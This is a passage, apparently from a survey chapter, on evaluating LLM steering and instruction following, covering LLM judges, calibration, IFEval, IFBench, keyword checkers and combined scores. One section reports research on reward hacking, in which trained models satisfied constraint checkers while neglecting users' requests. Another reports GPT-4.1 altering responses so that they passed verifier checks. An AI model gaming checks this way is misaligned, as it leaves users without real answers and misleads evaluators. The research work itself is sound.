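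People also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any judge can match their scores. All the raters scored a separate set of 30 responses, and the weighted kappa between them averaged 0.82. The judge's 0.779 for the concept rating is therefore close to human agreement. However, the concepts in that study were topics and objects, such as colours, which are easier to recognise than a tone or a rhetorical strategy. Xu and colleagues don't report how much people agree on SteerEval's concept scores, so it is hard to say whether a kappa of 0.83 at L1 leaves much room for improvement.

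### Presence and degree

SteerEval's five scores measure how present and how central a concept is, not its degree. If a user asks for a slightly enthusiastic answer, an ecstatic one is wrong but could still get a 4. To test control over degree, researchers need to request a specific degree and measure the response on the same scale.

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) asked models for a story with a given formality, a randomly chosen value between 0 and 1, and scored the result with a separate neural network. If the story missed the target, they told the model both the requested formality and the story's score, and had it try again, for up to five turns. They began each dialogue with an unrelated message to test whether control depended on what came before.

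Coverage and calibration were measured separately. Coverage is the share of the scale that a model can reach, to within 0.1, from at least 90% of the openings. Calibration is how closely the delivered value follows the requested one.

Coverage is difficult to establish because a model might reach a value only rarely. Cheng and colleagues divide the scale into N bins and calculate how many attempts they need. If each attempt has a probability of at least p of landing in a certain bin, the chance that m attempts all miss it is at most (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing at least one of N such bins is then at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below δ, they need

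m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p).

For example, with 10 bins and both p and δ set to 0.05, 104 attempts are enough. If a bin is still empty after that, the model very probably reaches it less than 5% of the time. The estimate of coverage comes from repeating the process from many openings and keeping only the bins the model reaches from all of them.

Without examples in the prompt, none of the three models tested (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B) covered the whole scale within five turns, and all leaned towards formal text. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole scale by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Qwen3-4B was the best calibrated, with a median error of 0.09. Feedback often made the models overshoot the target instead of settling on it.

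The examples may have helped partly because the model could copy them. Cheng and colleagues looked at three of Qwen3-4B's dialogues and found that the model tended to take the example closest to the requested formality and change a few words. When asked for about 26% formality, it wrote "wow i'm so tired of this weather". The prompt's example of 25% formality was "Wow I'm so tired".

Larger models did better but were still not well calibrated. Without examples, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had an average error of about 0.25. Choosing a formality at random would give an average error of 1/3, and always writing at 0.5 would give exactly 0.25. Average error alone is therefore weak evidence of control. Cheng and colleagues also report the correlation between requested and delivered values, which rose with model size before levelling off.

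A test of image generators shows most clearly why coverage and calibration need separate measures. Two of the models could produce the full range of colour saturation, but the saturation they delivered had little relation to the saturation requested (the correlation was below 0.1).

### Do people perceive the same degree?

The GenCtrl results for formality depend on an automatic scorer, and a score of 0.3 may not match what a reader would call slightly formal. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) compared automatic scores for emotions with human perception. They steered a version of Llama-3-8B towards six emotions, using eight steering strengths from 0 to 0.35. The 190 participants rated how strongly each text conveyed each emotion, from 0 to 7, with ten people rating each text, and an automatic classifier scored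 the same texts.

| Emotion | Average rating, unsteered | Average rating, strongest steering | Reliability of one rater | Correlation with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.43 | 0.985 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.36 | 0.973 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.42 | 0.813 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.24 | 0.971 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.33 | 0.758 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.05 | 0.157 |

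People noticed the steering for every emotion except surprise. But perceived joy peaked at 4.63, with a steering strength of 0.30, and then fell, so steering strength doesn't measure how strongly a text conveys an emotion. The texts also became harder to understand at strengths above roughly 0.15 to 0.2.

The reliability column estimates how much of the variation in one person's ratings reflects real differences between the texts. It is low throughout, so one person's opinion is a poor standard for judging degree. Averaging ten people's ratings raised reliability to between 0.71 and 0.87 for the first five emotions, but only to 0.28 for surprise. Tiwari's nine raters agreed far more closely, with an average correlation of 0.97 between pairs. Emotional intensity may be harder to agree on than the overall quality of a very weak model's answers.

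The high correlations with the classifier need some care because each one compares averages at just eight steering strengths, and averaging removes most of the disagreement about individual texts. The classifier's anger scores correlated with people's at 0.758, even though it apparently mistook much of the anger for disgust. As steering increased, its anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, while its disgust score rose above 0.5. People also noticed disgust and sadness in the angry texts, but gave clearly higher ratings for anger.

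### A setting for the degree of adherence

In *DIAL*, the number that sets the strength of a persona, here called α, works for other instructions too. The method starts from two sets of probabilities for the next token, one without the instruction (π_base) and one with it (π_prompted), and combines them:

π_α ∝ π_base^(1−α) × π_prompted^α

The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the next word must be "wonderful" or "fine", and "wonderful" has a probability of 0.2 without the instruction and 0.8 with it. Setting α to 1 gives "wonderful" a probability of 0.8, the same as ordinary prompting. Setting it to 0.5 gives 0.5, and 2 gives about 0.98. A small added network learns to reproduce these combined probabilities by changing the model's activations, so the model doesn't have to run twice for every token.

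Three LLM judges scored the responses for 100 concepts absent from the training data, and each response received the median of their scores. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average concept score rose smoothly from 0.20 at α = 0.5 to 1.42 at α = 2. This is good evidence that a higher setting produces more of the concept, but not that the setting is calibrated in the GenCtrl sense, because an α of 1 does not correspond to any particular target score. A test of calibration would need to set a target, such as 40 out of 100 for a humorous persona, and measure how far the responses fall from it.

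### Validating a judge at L1 and L2

A team that wants to use an LLM judge for both levels could validate it as follows.

1. **Write a separate rubric for each level.** At L1, describe the scores in terms of the intended effect and avoid naming any technique. At L2, score the aim and the manner separately, and specify how much of the response has to show the manner. Include borderline examples such as Response B.

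2. **Choose the test responses deliberately.** Take a separate sample for each level, with similar numbers of low, middle and high scores, so that easy zeros don't dominate. The L2 sample should include responses that achieve the aim in the wrong manner, such as enthusiasm without celebration. A judge that gives these high marks is really scoring L1.

3. **Get several people to rate each response.** They should not know the judge's score or the method behind the response. If one rater has a reliability of 0.33, as for anger in the study by Diallo and colleagues, the standard Spearman–Brown formula predicts about 0.60 for the average of three raters and 0.71 for five.

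4. **Report several measures for each level.** These should include the share of identical scores, the average amount by which the judge scores too high or too low, weighted kappa and a correlation. Agreement between people provides a reference point. Then recalculate everything using only the responses in which people found at least some of the behaviour. Scoring some responses twice will also reveal whether the judge is consistent.

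5. **Read the disagreements.** If many have the same cause, as with "Explain a belief", revise the rubric and test it on new responses. The old ones would make the revision look better than it is.

6. **Compare the judge's errors across steering methods.** Xu and colleagues argue that using the same judge throughout makes comparisons fair, but this holds only if the judge treats every method alike. If it overrates prompted responses by 0.3 points and scores steered ones correctly, prompting will appear to win by 0.3 when the two are equally good.

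## How can adherence to exact wording be scored?

A short program can often score adherence at the wording level (L3), because the requested feature is either in the text or not. The program takes little compute and always returns the same result for the same response, which an LLM judge may not. But the programmer has to define exactly what counts, which requires several decisions even for an instruction like "include the word hooray".

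### IFEval and its two kinds of accuracy

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which became the most popular benchmark of this kind. Zhou and colleagues considered human ratings too slow and expensive and did not want the results to depend on an LLM judge's ability, so they chose 25 types of instruction that a program can verify, such as including a keyword, avoiding commas or ending with an exact phrase. IFEval has 541 prompts, each of which adds one or more of these instructions to an ordinary task.

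Strict accuracy is measured by checking each response exactly as the model wrote it. Suppose an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model puts the last sentence in bold. Bold formatting adds asterisks, so a search for the exact phrase fails, although any reader would accept the ending.

Loose accuracy allows for such cases by checking edited copies of the response as well as the original, and passing the response if any version satisfies the check. The program can remove asterisks, the first line (often "Sure, here it is:"), the last line (often "Hope it helps."), or any combination of these, which gives eight versions including the original. However, some wrong responses now pass. For example, a response with a first line of 10 words followed by 45 more exceeds a 50-word limit, but passes once the first line is removed. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues use loose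 accuracy only as a supplement to strict accuracy.

In November 2023 tests, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the instructions by the strict measure and 85.4% by the loose one, so formatting and opening remarks explained few of its failures. Its strict score for whole prompts was lower, at 76.9%, because missing one instruction fails the whole prompt.

Flaws in the benchmark caused some failures. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) describes a prompt that requires the character "#" at least four times, although the checking program could count only the letters a to z. Another prompt requires the model to repeat a sentence that contains commas and also to avoid commas.

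### New constraints in IFBench

By 2025, even some models with two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argued that most models had learned IFEval's particular constraint types instead of a general ability to follow exact instructions. To test this, they built IFBench, which has 58 new constraints and 300 prompts. Most of the tasks come from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, and annotators checked that each constraint suited its task.

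Several IFBench constraints make an L3 request harder by fixing a position or a count. For example, one requires a keyword to appear at a specific word position in a specific sentence, and another requires four keywords to appear once, twice, three times and five times, respectively. Others are less natural, such as alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables.

When IFBench appeared, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. The drop from their IFEval scores is weak evidence of overfitting, because IFBench's constraints are also harder. Pyatkin and colleagues tested for overfitting more directly by training a model on IFEval's constraint types with different numbers. For example, a limit on sentences might be between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in the test. This model consistently did worse on IFEval than one trained on the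 test's own range, so part of what models learn is specific to the numbers used in training.

Scores have since risen substantially. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a public leaderboard, lists Grok 4.3 (Medium) first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 (Reasoning) and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each, a difference of about one prompt on a 300-prompt test. Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, reports that Artificial Analysis added the benchmark in 2025 to its Intelligence Index, which combines several evaluations into one score. But IFBench's constraints and checking code are public, so developers can train for them as they did for IFEval, and such training may account for some of the rise.

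### A common format for rules

IFEval and IFBench have a separate piece of code for each type of constraint. Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *LexInstructEval*, instead write every constraint in one format with three parts: a procedure, a relation and a value. Suppose the last sentence of the second paragraph has to contain "hooray". The rule would be:

- **Procedure:** paragraph @2, then sentence @-1
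- **Relation:** contain
- **Value:** "hooray"

The symbol @ selects a unit of text by its position, and -1 means the last one. Other symbols select the text before, after or between units, and # counts units. The units range from the whole answer down to single letters, and a rule can also define its own pattern.

The checking engine first follows the procedure to narrow the whole answer to its second paragraph, and then to that paragraph's last sentence. It then selects a count for comparison if the procedure ends with #, and the text itself otherwise. Finally, it applies the relation and returns true or false. The format allows "greater than" only for counts and "contain" only for text, which rules out meaningless checks such as whether a sentence is greater than 5.

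If a rule requires "hooray" in every paragraph, an answer with even one paragraph that lacks it fails the rule. In ordinary logic, "every bullet point starts with hooray" is true of an answer with no bullet points, so a test designer who wants bullet points has to add a second rule that requires some.

Ren and colleagues compared the engine with human experts on 500 cases and found 97% agreement. The benchmark has 2,475 instructions in English and Chinese, and OpenAI's o3, the best model they tested in 2025, had a strict accuracy of 70.2%. When they compared o3 and DeepSeek-R1 more closely, accuracy usually fell more steeply when a rule had more steps to locate the text than when a prompt had more rules. A request for a word in a particular place may therefore be much harder than a request for the word anywhere.

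### Checking for a single word

This example reuses the new driver's motorway question, adding a request to include the word "hooray". Read literally, the request would allow "I won't say hooray yet". But SteerEval's full concept is "Use hooray to express enthusiasm", so the right verdicts below depend on whether the word expresses enthusiasm. Each response continues with "Check the tyres, fuel and route."

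There are four versions of the check:

- **Exact characters** searches for "hooray" in lower case.
- **Any capitals** does the same but ignores the difference between capital and small letters.
- **Whole word** also requires a word boundary on each side, using the search pattern `\bhooray\b`.
- **Unquoted only** deletes everything in quotation marks and then applies the whole-word check.

Wrong verdicts are in bold.

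| Response begins | Right verdict | Exact characters | Any capitals | Whole word | Unquoted only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You passed, hooray! | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Hooray, you passed! | Pass | **Fail** | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| You passed, `_hooray_`! | Pass | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | **Fail** |
| Everyone here is shouting "hooray" for you! | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |
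| Save the hoorays for later. | Fail | **Pass** | **Pass** | Fail | Fail |
| The word "hooray" has six letters. | Fail | **Pass** | **Pass** | **Pass** | Fail |
| I won't say hooray yet. | Fail | **Pass** | **Pass** | **Pass** | **Pass** |

Ignoring capitals clearly improves the check. Each later refinement fixes one error but introduces another, so the last three versions each make three mistakes. The whole-word check correctly rejects "hoorays", but it also rejects the response in italics, which should pass. Markdown, a common way of formatting text, can mark italics with underscores, which search patterns usually treat as part of a word. Removing formatting marks before the search solves this problem.

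Quotation is harder to handle. Deleting quoted text catches the remark about six letters, but it also removes a valid cheer in quotation marks. A rule against negative words would catch "I won't say hooray yet", but it would also fail "I can't help it, hooray!" The best simple choice is probably to remove formatting and then check for the whole word. The two remaining errors depend on what the sentence means, which cannot be determined by searching for characters.

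A check that works for one word may also fail for the next L3 request. For example, putting "(i.e.," into the whole-word pattern makes the check reject nearly every correct answer. The pattern requires a boundary between a letter and a non-letter, but the bracket normally follows a space, and neither is a letter.

### Which errors are more common

In the published audits, programs wrongly fail responses more often than they wrongly pass them. For *CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark of instruction following in Brazilian Portuguese, a person judged 100 cases without seeing the program's verdicts. The person agreed with all 53 passes but only 39 of the 47 fails. Five of the eight errors came from one check for bullet lists, whose minimum number of items did not match the prompt's wording.

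*CAPITU* concludes that its scores are lower bounds on what the models can do. That is probably right, but finding no errors in 53 passes does not rule out a true error rate of about 5%.

Programs that compare mathematical answers make similar mistakes. In a review of earlier studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a rule-based program that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on one benchmark and accepted no wrong ones. Small differences in settings can have large effects. Four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers, and in one of them, spaces and punctuation caused most of the failures. Two teams that report "programmatic accuracy" may therefore have measured different things.

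These audits cover only whether a response met the stated constraint. A response can meet it and still be useless.

### Passing the check without answering the question

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes answering a user's request from complying with the constraint. Users want both, but IFBench's programs check only compliance. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave an explanation that LLM judges rated 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The program passed this response, but the judges rated it 2.00.

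Among the frontier models in the study, those with higher IFBench scores tended to give lower-quality answers. In a further comparison, all the models answered well without the constraint, but those with the highest IFBench scores lost the most quality when it was added. Some constraints, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, unavoidably lower quality. But an explanation can easily include five numbers, so DeepSeek could have met that constraint without giving a poor answer.

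The problem gets worse when developers use the same programs in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several responses to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the program checks only the constraint, the model can learn to satisfy it and neglect the request. This is called reward hacking, earning a high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. In one of the examples Yoon and colleagues give, a user asked for an explanation of some code, with no word appearing more than five times, and the trained model replied "config". In another, a user asked for definitions of four musical terms in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points, and the model listed the terms without defining them.

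Pyatkin and colleagues had already seen this behaviour in their own models. They tried adding 1 to the reward when a separate model of human preferences rated the answer highly, and subtracting 0.5 when it did not. Compared with training on the constraints alone, this raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, from 21.3 to 31.6, but lowered the IFBench score from 44.6 to 30.

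The remedy that Yoon and colleagues propose, CALIF, needs no additional model. It starts from a rule of probability. For a request x, a constraint c and an answer y,

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) × p(y | x).

The program checks only the first factor on the right, which is the probability that the answer meets the constraint. The second factor is how likely the answer would be if the user had made the request without the constraint. For example, "Config" is an unlikely reply to someone who wants to understand a piece of code.

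CALIF estimates the second factor with the model as it was before this training. It calculates ℓ, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens given only the request. It also calculates ℓ for two answers that the original model wrote: ℓ₀ for its answer to the request with the constraint, and ℓ₁ for its answer without it. Usually ℓ₀ is lower, and the reward then depends on where the new answer falls:

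- Below ℓ₀, the answer gets only the program's reward.
- From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁, it gets an extra 0.1, provided that it met at least one constraint.
- Above ℓ₁, it gets nothing.

Suppose ℓ₀ is -2.0 and ℓ₁ is -1.2, and three answers all include "hooray" as requested. An answer that consists only of the word "hooray" might have an ℓ of -5 and score 1. An answer that gives useful advice about tyres might have an ℓ of -1.5 and score 1.1. An answer that repeats one predictable sentence for a page might have an ℓ of -0.5 and score 0.

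The upper limit can penalize a likely answer, but training without one can make responses worse. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded higher values of ℓ with no upper limit, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, learned to write long, repetitive text. Its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

They compared CALIF with ordinary training in five settings, using models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The averages on IFBench were:

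| Training | Constraint satisfaction (out of 100) | Answer quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Program's reward alone | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF improved constraint satisfaction less than half as much as ordinary training did, but much of ordinary training's gain came from poor answers. When ordinary training turned a failed check into a pass, quality fell by 2.05 points on average, compared with 0.28 for CALIF. A standard alternative is to penalize the model more heavily for moving away from its original behaviour. For Qwen3-1.7B, a penalty strong enough to preserve quality raised constraint satisfaction only from 22.22 to 23.00, while CALIF reached 28.78 with about the same quality.

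SteerEval's separate relevance rating offers only limited protection against answers that satisfy the constraint but neglect the request. Xu and colleagues tell the judge to consider whether the response is on topic and to ignore how informative it is, so a bare list of the four musical terms could score well for relevance.

### SteerEval's rubric does not fit exact wording

Xu and colleagues require every L3 concept to be checkable by a keyword search or similar pattern matching. But they score L3 with the same judge and rubric as the other levels, so a phrase that is copied but not integrated gets a 1, a passing mention gets a 2, and only a dominant theme gets a 4.

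The answer "You passed, hooray! Now check the tyres, fuel and route" does everything the L3 request demands. But "hooray" is a small part of an answer about preparing a car, so a judge who follows the rubric closely could give it a 2. To make "hooray" the dominant theme, a model would have to repeat the word or write about cheering, and either would probably make the answer worse. The score of 1 is also awkward at L3, because the task is to reproduce a given piece of text.

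Xu and colleagues do not discuss this mismatch, so we can only infer its effect on their results. The published averages are ambiguous. With a simple prompt, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct averaged 2.57 on the L3 sentiment concepts. That could mean that 64% of its answers earned a 4 and the rest left the feature out, which would be a serious failure of control. But the average would be the same if every answer had the feature and earned a 2 or a 3, which would be complete success.

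The judge may be as lenient here as it seems to be at L2. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 3.32 on the L3 personality concepts when given three example pairs, so at least 32% of its answers got a 4. Yet few of its answers can have had a term like "self-authored" as their main theme. The judge may be giving credit for the broader aim, which for "self-authored" is autonomy.

The judge's close agreement with people at L3 shows that it applies the scale as they do, not that the scale suits the request. If people also give a single natural "hooray" a 2, the agreement is perfect, but both scores make full compliance look like half a success.

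A program could check how much the mismatch matters by finding the share of SteerEval's L3 responses that contain the required feature, at least for concepts with a clear pattern, and comparing it with the judge's scores. The three main domains have 12,960 L3 responses across all models and conditions. The mismatch would be harmless if nearly all responses with one natural "hooray" got a 4. If many got a 2, the L3 scores would understate control, and part of any difference between L2 and L3 would come from the rubric.

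The recount would probably not change the results for the simplest steering vectors. A response that contains the feature should get at least a 1, even if it uses the feature badly. DiffMean averaged 0.07 or less at L3 in six of the nine combinations of model and domain, so at most about 7% of the responses in each of those six could have contained the feature. The results for prompting and RePS are less certain because their averages are in the middle of the scale.

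### What a judge can add

There is still a good case for using a judge at L3. A program would pass "Check the tyres, fuel and route. Hooray." even though the last word seems to have been added only to satisfy the request. A judge can recognise this and also tell that "I won't say hooray yet" isn't a cheer.

Scoring is difficult when one number covers both whether a required word appears and whether it is used as intended. A program could first check whether the word, such as "hooray", is in the response. If it is, a judge could then decide, yes or no, whether the word expresses enthusiasm there. "You passed, hooray!" would pass both checks, while a remark that "hooray" has six letters would pass only the first. A response without the word would fail the first check, however cheerful it was.

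A checking program should receive the model's response directly. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-4.1 passes responses to such programs. In 23 cases, GPT-4.1 changed the text instead of copying it, and the changed version satisfied an instruction that the original broke.

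## How can scores be combined and compared across levels?

Besides the concept score, SteerEval's judge gives each response an instruction score for relevance to the question and a fluency score for language quality, both from 0 to 4. Xu and colleagues report all three scores and combine them into one number.

| Score | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A different topic, such as car maintenance in reply to a question about pasta | Word salad |
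| 1 | A superficial link, such as snakes in reply to a question about Python programming | Errors that obscure the meaning |
| 2 | A related but different subtopic | Understandable but awkward |
| 3 | The right topic, perhaps without depth | Fluent with minor flaws |
| 4 | The specific topic of the question | Natural and flawless |

The instruction score covers only the topic, so bad advice can get full marks. If a new driver asks what to check before a motorway trip, "Check that the tyres are completely flat" is a relevant and fluent reply, so it could get a 4 on both scales. A full-page reply to a request for a two-line message would also lose no marks.

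In the three main domains, unsteered models average 3.72 to 4.00 for instruction and 3.64 to 3.81 for fluency, close to the maximum on both scales. The two ratings are therefore mainly useful for detecting damage from steering.

### The harmonic mean

For a response with concept score C, instruction score I and fluency score F, the combined score is the harmonic mean:

HM = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

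Combining the three scores with a harmonic mean gives 0 if any of them is 0. The harmonic mean is never higher than the ordinary average, and it falls well below it when one score is much lower than the others. Wu and colleagues used the same formula in AxBench, with ratings from 0 to 2.

| Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
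| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 2.67 | 0.00 |

The last row shows why the harmonic mean is used. A model that ignores the behavioural request but answers the question well would get two thirds of the marks with an ordinary average, but it gets zero with the harmonic mean. The formula also treats the three scores as interchangeable. A good answer with a poor attempt at the concept gets a 2, and so does a vivid expression of the concept in broken English, although most users would much prefer the first.

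### Averaging before or after the formula

A table of results needs an average over many responses, and there are two ways to get one. Researchers can apply the formula to each response and then average the results, or they can average each of the three scores first and apply the formula once. Xu and colleagues don't state which they did, but their figures settle the matter. For RePS at L3 in language features, on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, the average scores are 2.07 for concept, 3.52 for instruction and 2.89 for fluency. Applying the formula to these averages gives

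3 / (1/2.07 + 1/3.52 + 1/2.89) ≈ 2.70,

but the reported figure is 2.00. The averaging must therefore come after the formula. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, use the same combined score and state both the order and the rule about zeros explicitly.

The difference arises because responses vary. Suppose one method produces two responses that each score 2 for concept and 4 for both instruction and fluency. Each has a harmonic mean of 3, so the average is 3. Another method produces one response that scores 4 on all three scales and one that scores 0 for concept and 4 on the other two. Their harmonic means are 4 and 0, so the average is 2. Both methods have the same average concept, instruction and fluency scores, so applying the formula to those averages would give 3 for each and hide the second method's unreliability.

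The gap of 0.70 for RePS thus implies that its scores varied considerably between responses, but not necessarily that steering damaged the answers. The unsteered model has an even larger gap at L1 (2.16 against 1.38). Its answers were relevant and fluent, and the gap comes mostly from those that lack the concept.

The RePS figures give better evidence of damage. As the table shows, an answer that scores 4 for both instruction and fluency has a harmonic mean at least as high as its concept score. If every RePS answer had scored 4 on both, the combined average could not have been lower than the concept average. It is slightly lower (2.00 against 2.07), so some answers that showed the concept must have lost marks for instruction or fluency. With zero-shot prompting, which gives the model the request without examples, the combined average is higher than the concept average (3.21 against 2.85).

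The order of averaging can also change which method scores higher. For language features at L1 on Gemma, RePS has a combined score of 2.82 and zero-shot prompting has 2.72. If we apply the formula to the averages instead, prompting leads 3.29 to 3.25. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) describes the same problem with a popular measure of classifiers, which researchers had been calculating with two different formulas under one name. The two formulas' results can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and can rank classifiers differently.

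### Side effects as distances

Steering can change more than relevance and fluency. For example, a vector for enthusiasm might make answers longer or less formal, and SteerEval doesn't score length or formality. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* measures such changes by representing each text as a point in a space whose dimensions are reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Fixed formulas calculate these values, so a bad result can't be due to an LLM judge's errors.

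Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4. The user wants it to be harder to read by 0.4 and no more or less formal, so the goal is the point (0.7, 0.4). The model's version lands at (0.6, 0.7). Three numbers describe what went wrong:

- **Steering error** is the straight-line distance from the result to the goal, √(0.1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.32.
- **Miscalibration** is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. The text fell short by 0.1 out of 0.4, which gives 0.25.
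- **Orthogonality**, the measure of side effects, is the distance moved at right angles to the request, divided by the total distance moved. The text moved 0.3 sideways and about 0.42 in all, which gives 0.71.

The main test has 64 texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and plot synopses, with 32 goals for each text. Every goal changes three attributes and keeps the fourth the same. The goals are spread evenly over the attribute space, so an unusual request such as "more formal but shorter" counts as much as a common one such as "more formal and longer".

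Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.455 for Llama-3.1-70B, but side effects hardly improved. Llama-3.3-70B did best on side effects but still had a median of 0.718, so most of its movement was typically in unrequested directions. Its median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing the attributes at random.

One cause is that models tend to change some attributes together. When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama-3.3-70B tended to make it more formal as well. Its median error was 0.404 when asked to move both attributes in the same direction and 0.535 when asked to move them in opposite directions.

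Side effects remained severe with every prompt tested, even when the prompt told the model not to change anything else. Generating several versions and keeping the one closest to the goal worked better. With four versions, Llama-3.1-8B had a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one. However, each further doubling reduced the error by at most 0.031.

Reinforcement learning also helped in a simpler test of only reading difficulty and formality. Training Llama-3.1-8B to reduce its steering error cut the average error from 0.300 to 0.119, almost entirely through better calibration. Average orthogonality, which measures side effects (lower is better), rose from 0.147 to 0.160. When the reward depended on orthogonality alone, orthogonality fell to 0.025, but miscalibration rose from 0.986 to 1.463. Before training, the model had copied the source text unchanged in 13% of cases,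 which causes no side effects. Side-effect scores therefore have to be read alongside adherence scores, for the same reason that SteerEval's combined score needs the concept score.

Orthogonality has a weakness as a measure of harm because it is the proportion of a text's movement that is sideways. A text that moves only sideways scores 1 whether it moves by 0.02 or 0.6, though only the larger change would bother a reader. The sideways distance itself would be easier to interpret, at least when comparing methods that change texts by very different amounts.

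### Damage to a model's abilities

Yang and colleagues built SteerScope, an evaluation suite with a much broader list of possible side effects. They compared 23 methods on two sizes of Gemma-2 using 15 metrics. One metric is the strength of the concept, rated from 0 to 2. Eleven cover side effects: relevance, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, exact instruction following (with IFEval), truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones. The other three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages, how many training examples a method needs, and how much its results depend on which examples it gets.

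The composite score for side effects is the average of eleven losses, one for each side effect. Each loss is the amount by which a metric worsens relative to the unsteered model, divided by the length of the metric's scale. If relevance falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 2, the loss is 0.4 / 2 = 0.2. A composite of 0.10 means that the average loss is 10% of the scale.

Most methods have an adjustable strength, so a single pair of scores would depend on the strength chosen. Yang and colleagues therefore run each adjustable method at several strengths, usually 14, and plot the composite loss against the strength of the concept. This gives a curve for each of these methods and a single point for prompting. If a method's curve passes through a point with more of the concept and a lower loss than prompting, that method is better whatever the user's priorities.

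No activation-based method achieved this on either model. Some produced more of the concept than prompting did, but they always did more damage. A-PSR, which learns a steering direction for every layer and varies the strength from token to token, was the most effective. On Gemma-2-9B it raised the concept score by 1.30 points, with a composite loss of 0.12.

The figures for the smaller model, from 50 concepts with English prompts, show how much the methods differ. Each is the change from the unsteered model's score on a scale from 0 to 2.

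| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

RePS added about as much of the concept as prompting did, but reduced relevance by more than four times as much. Its loss of relevance grew to 0.82 when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, while its gain in concept barely changed. Most of the other methods also reduced relevance more in these languages. Someone who tested only for the concept would have concluded that the steering worked equally well in every language.

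Giving the eleven side effects equal weight is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of them, on both models, no other method beat prompting on both concept and damage. When the weights were concentrated on a few metrics, the figure was 88.6% for the smaller model and 92.1% for the larger. This is strong evidence that the result doesn't depend on equal weights. But prompting isn't the best choice for everyone, since some users would accept A-PSR's extra damage to get more of the concept.

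The composite can also hide a serious problem. If steering made a model comply with an additional 50% of harmful requests and changed nothing else, the composite would rise by only 0.5 / 11 ≈ 0.045. Gains on one metric can cancel losses on another, so the separate metrics are more useful for deciding whether a steered model is safe to use.

SteerScope takes its concepts from AxBench, which has no specification levels, so its results don't show whether steering towards an exact phrase does more damage than steering towards a general intent. SteerEval has the levels, but it measures damage only with an instruction score and a fluency score, which can miss a loss of knowledge. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a commercial tool that steers with features from a sparse autoencoder. They asked for 14 behaviours, such as humour and empathy,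 while the model answered 171 multiple-choice questions from academic subjects. Llama-8B answered 64.1% correctly without steering, 66.2% when the prompt asked for the behaviour, and 46.3% with Auto Steer. For Llama-70B, the figures were 85.5%, 86.9% and 73.4%. SteerEval's instruction score would not necessarily fall in such a case, because a wrong answer to a physics question is still about physics. The fluency score might reflect some of the damage, because many of the answers also became incoherent.

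### Correcting for the base rate

Sprejer and colleagues also found that some behaviours appeared much more often than others without steering. With no behavioural request, both models averaged 4.9 out of 5 for being professional and 1.0 for being humorous. A steered score of 4.9 would therefore be a gain of 3.9 points for humour but no gain for professionalism.

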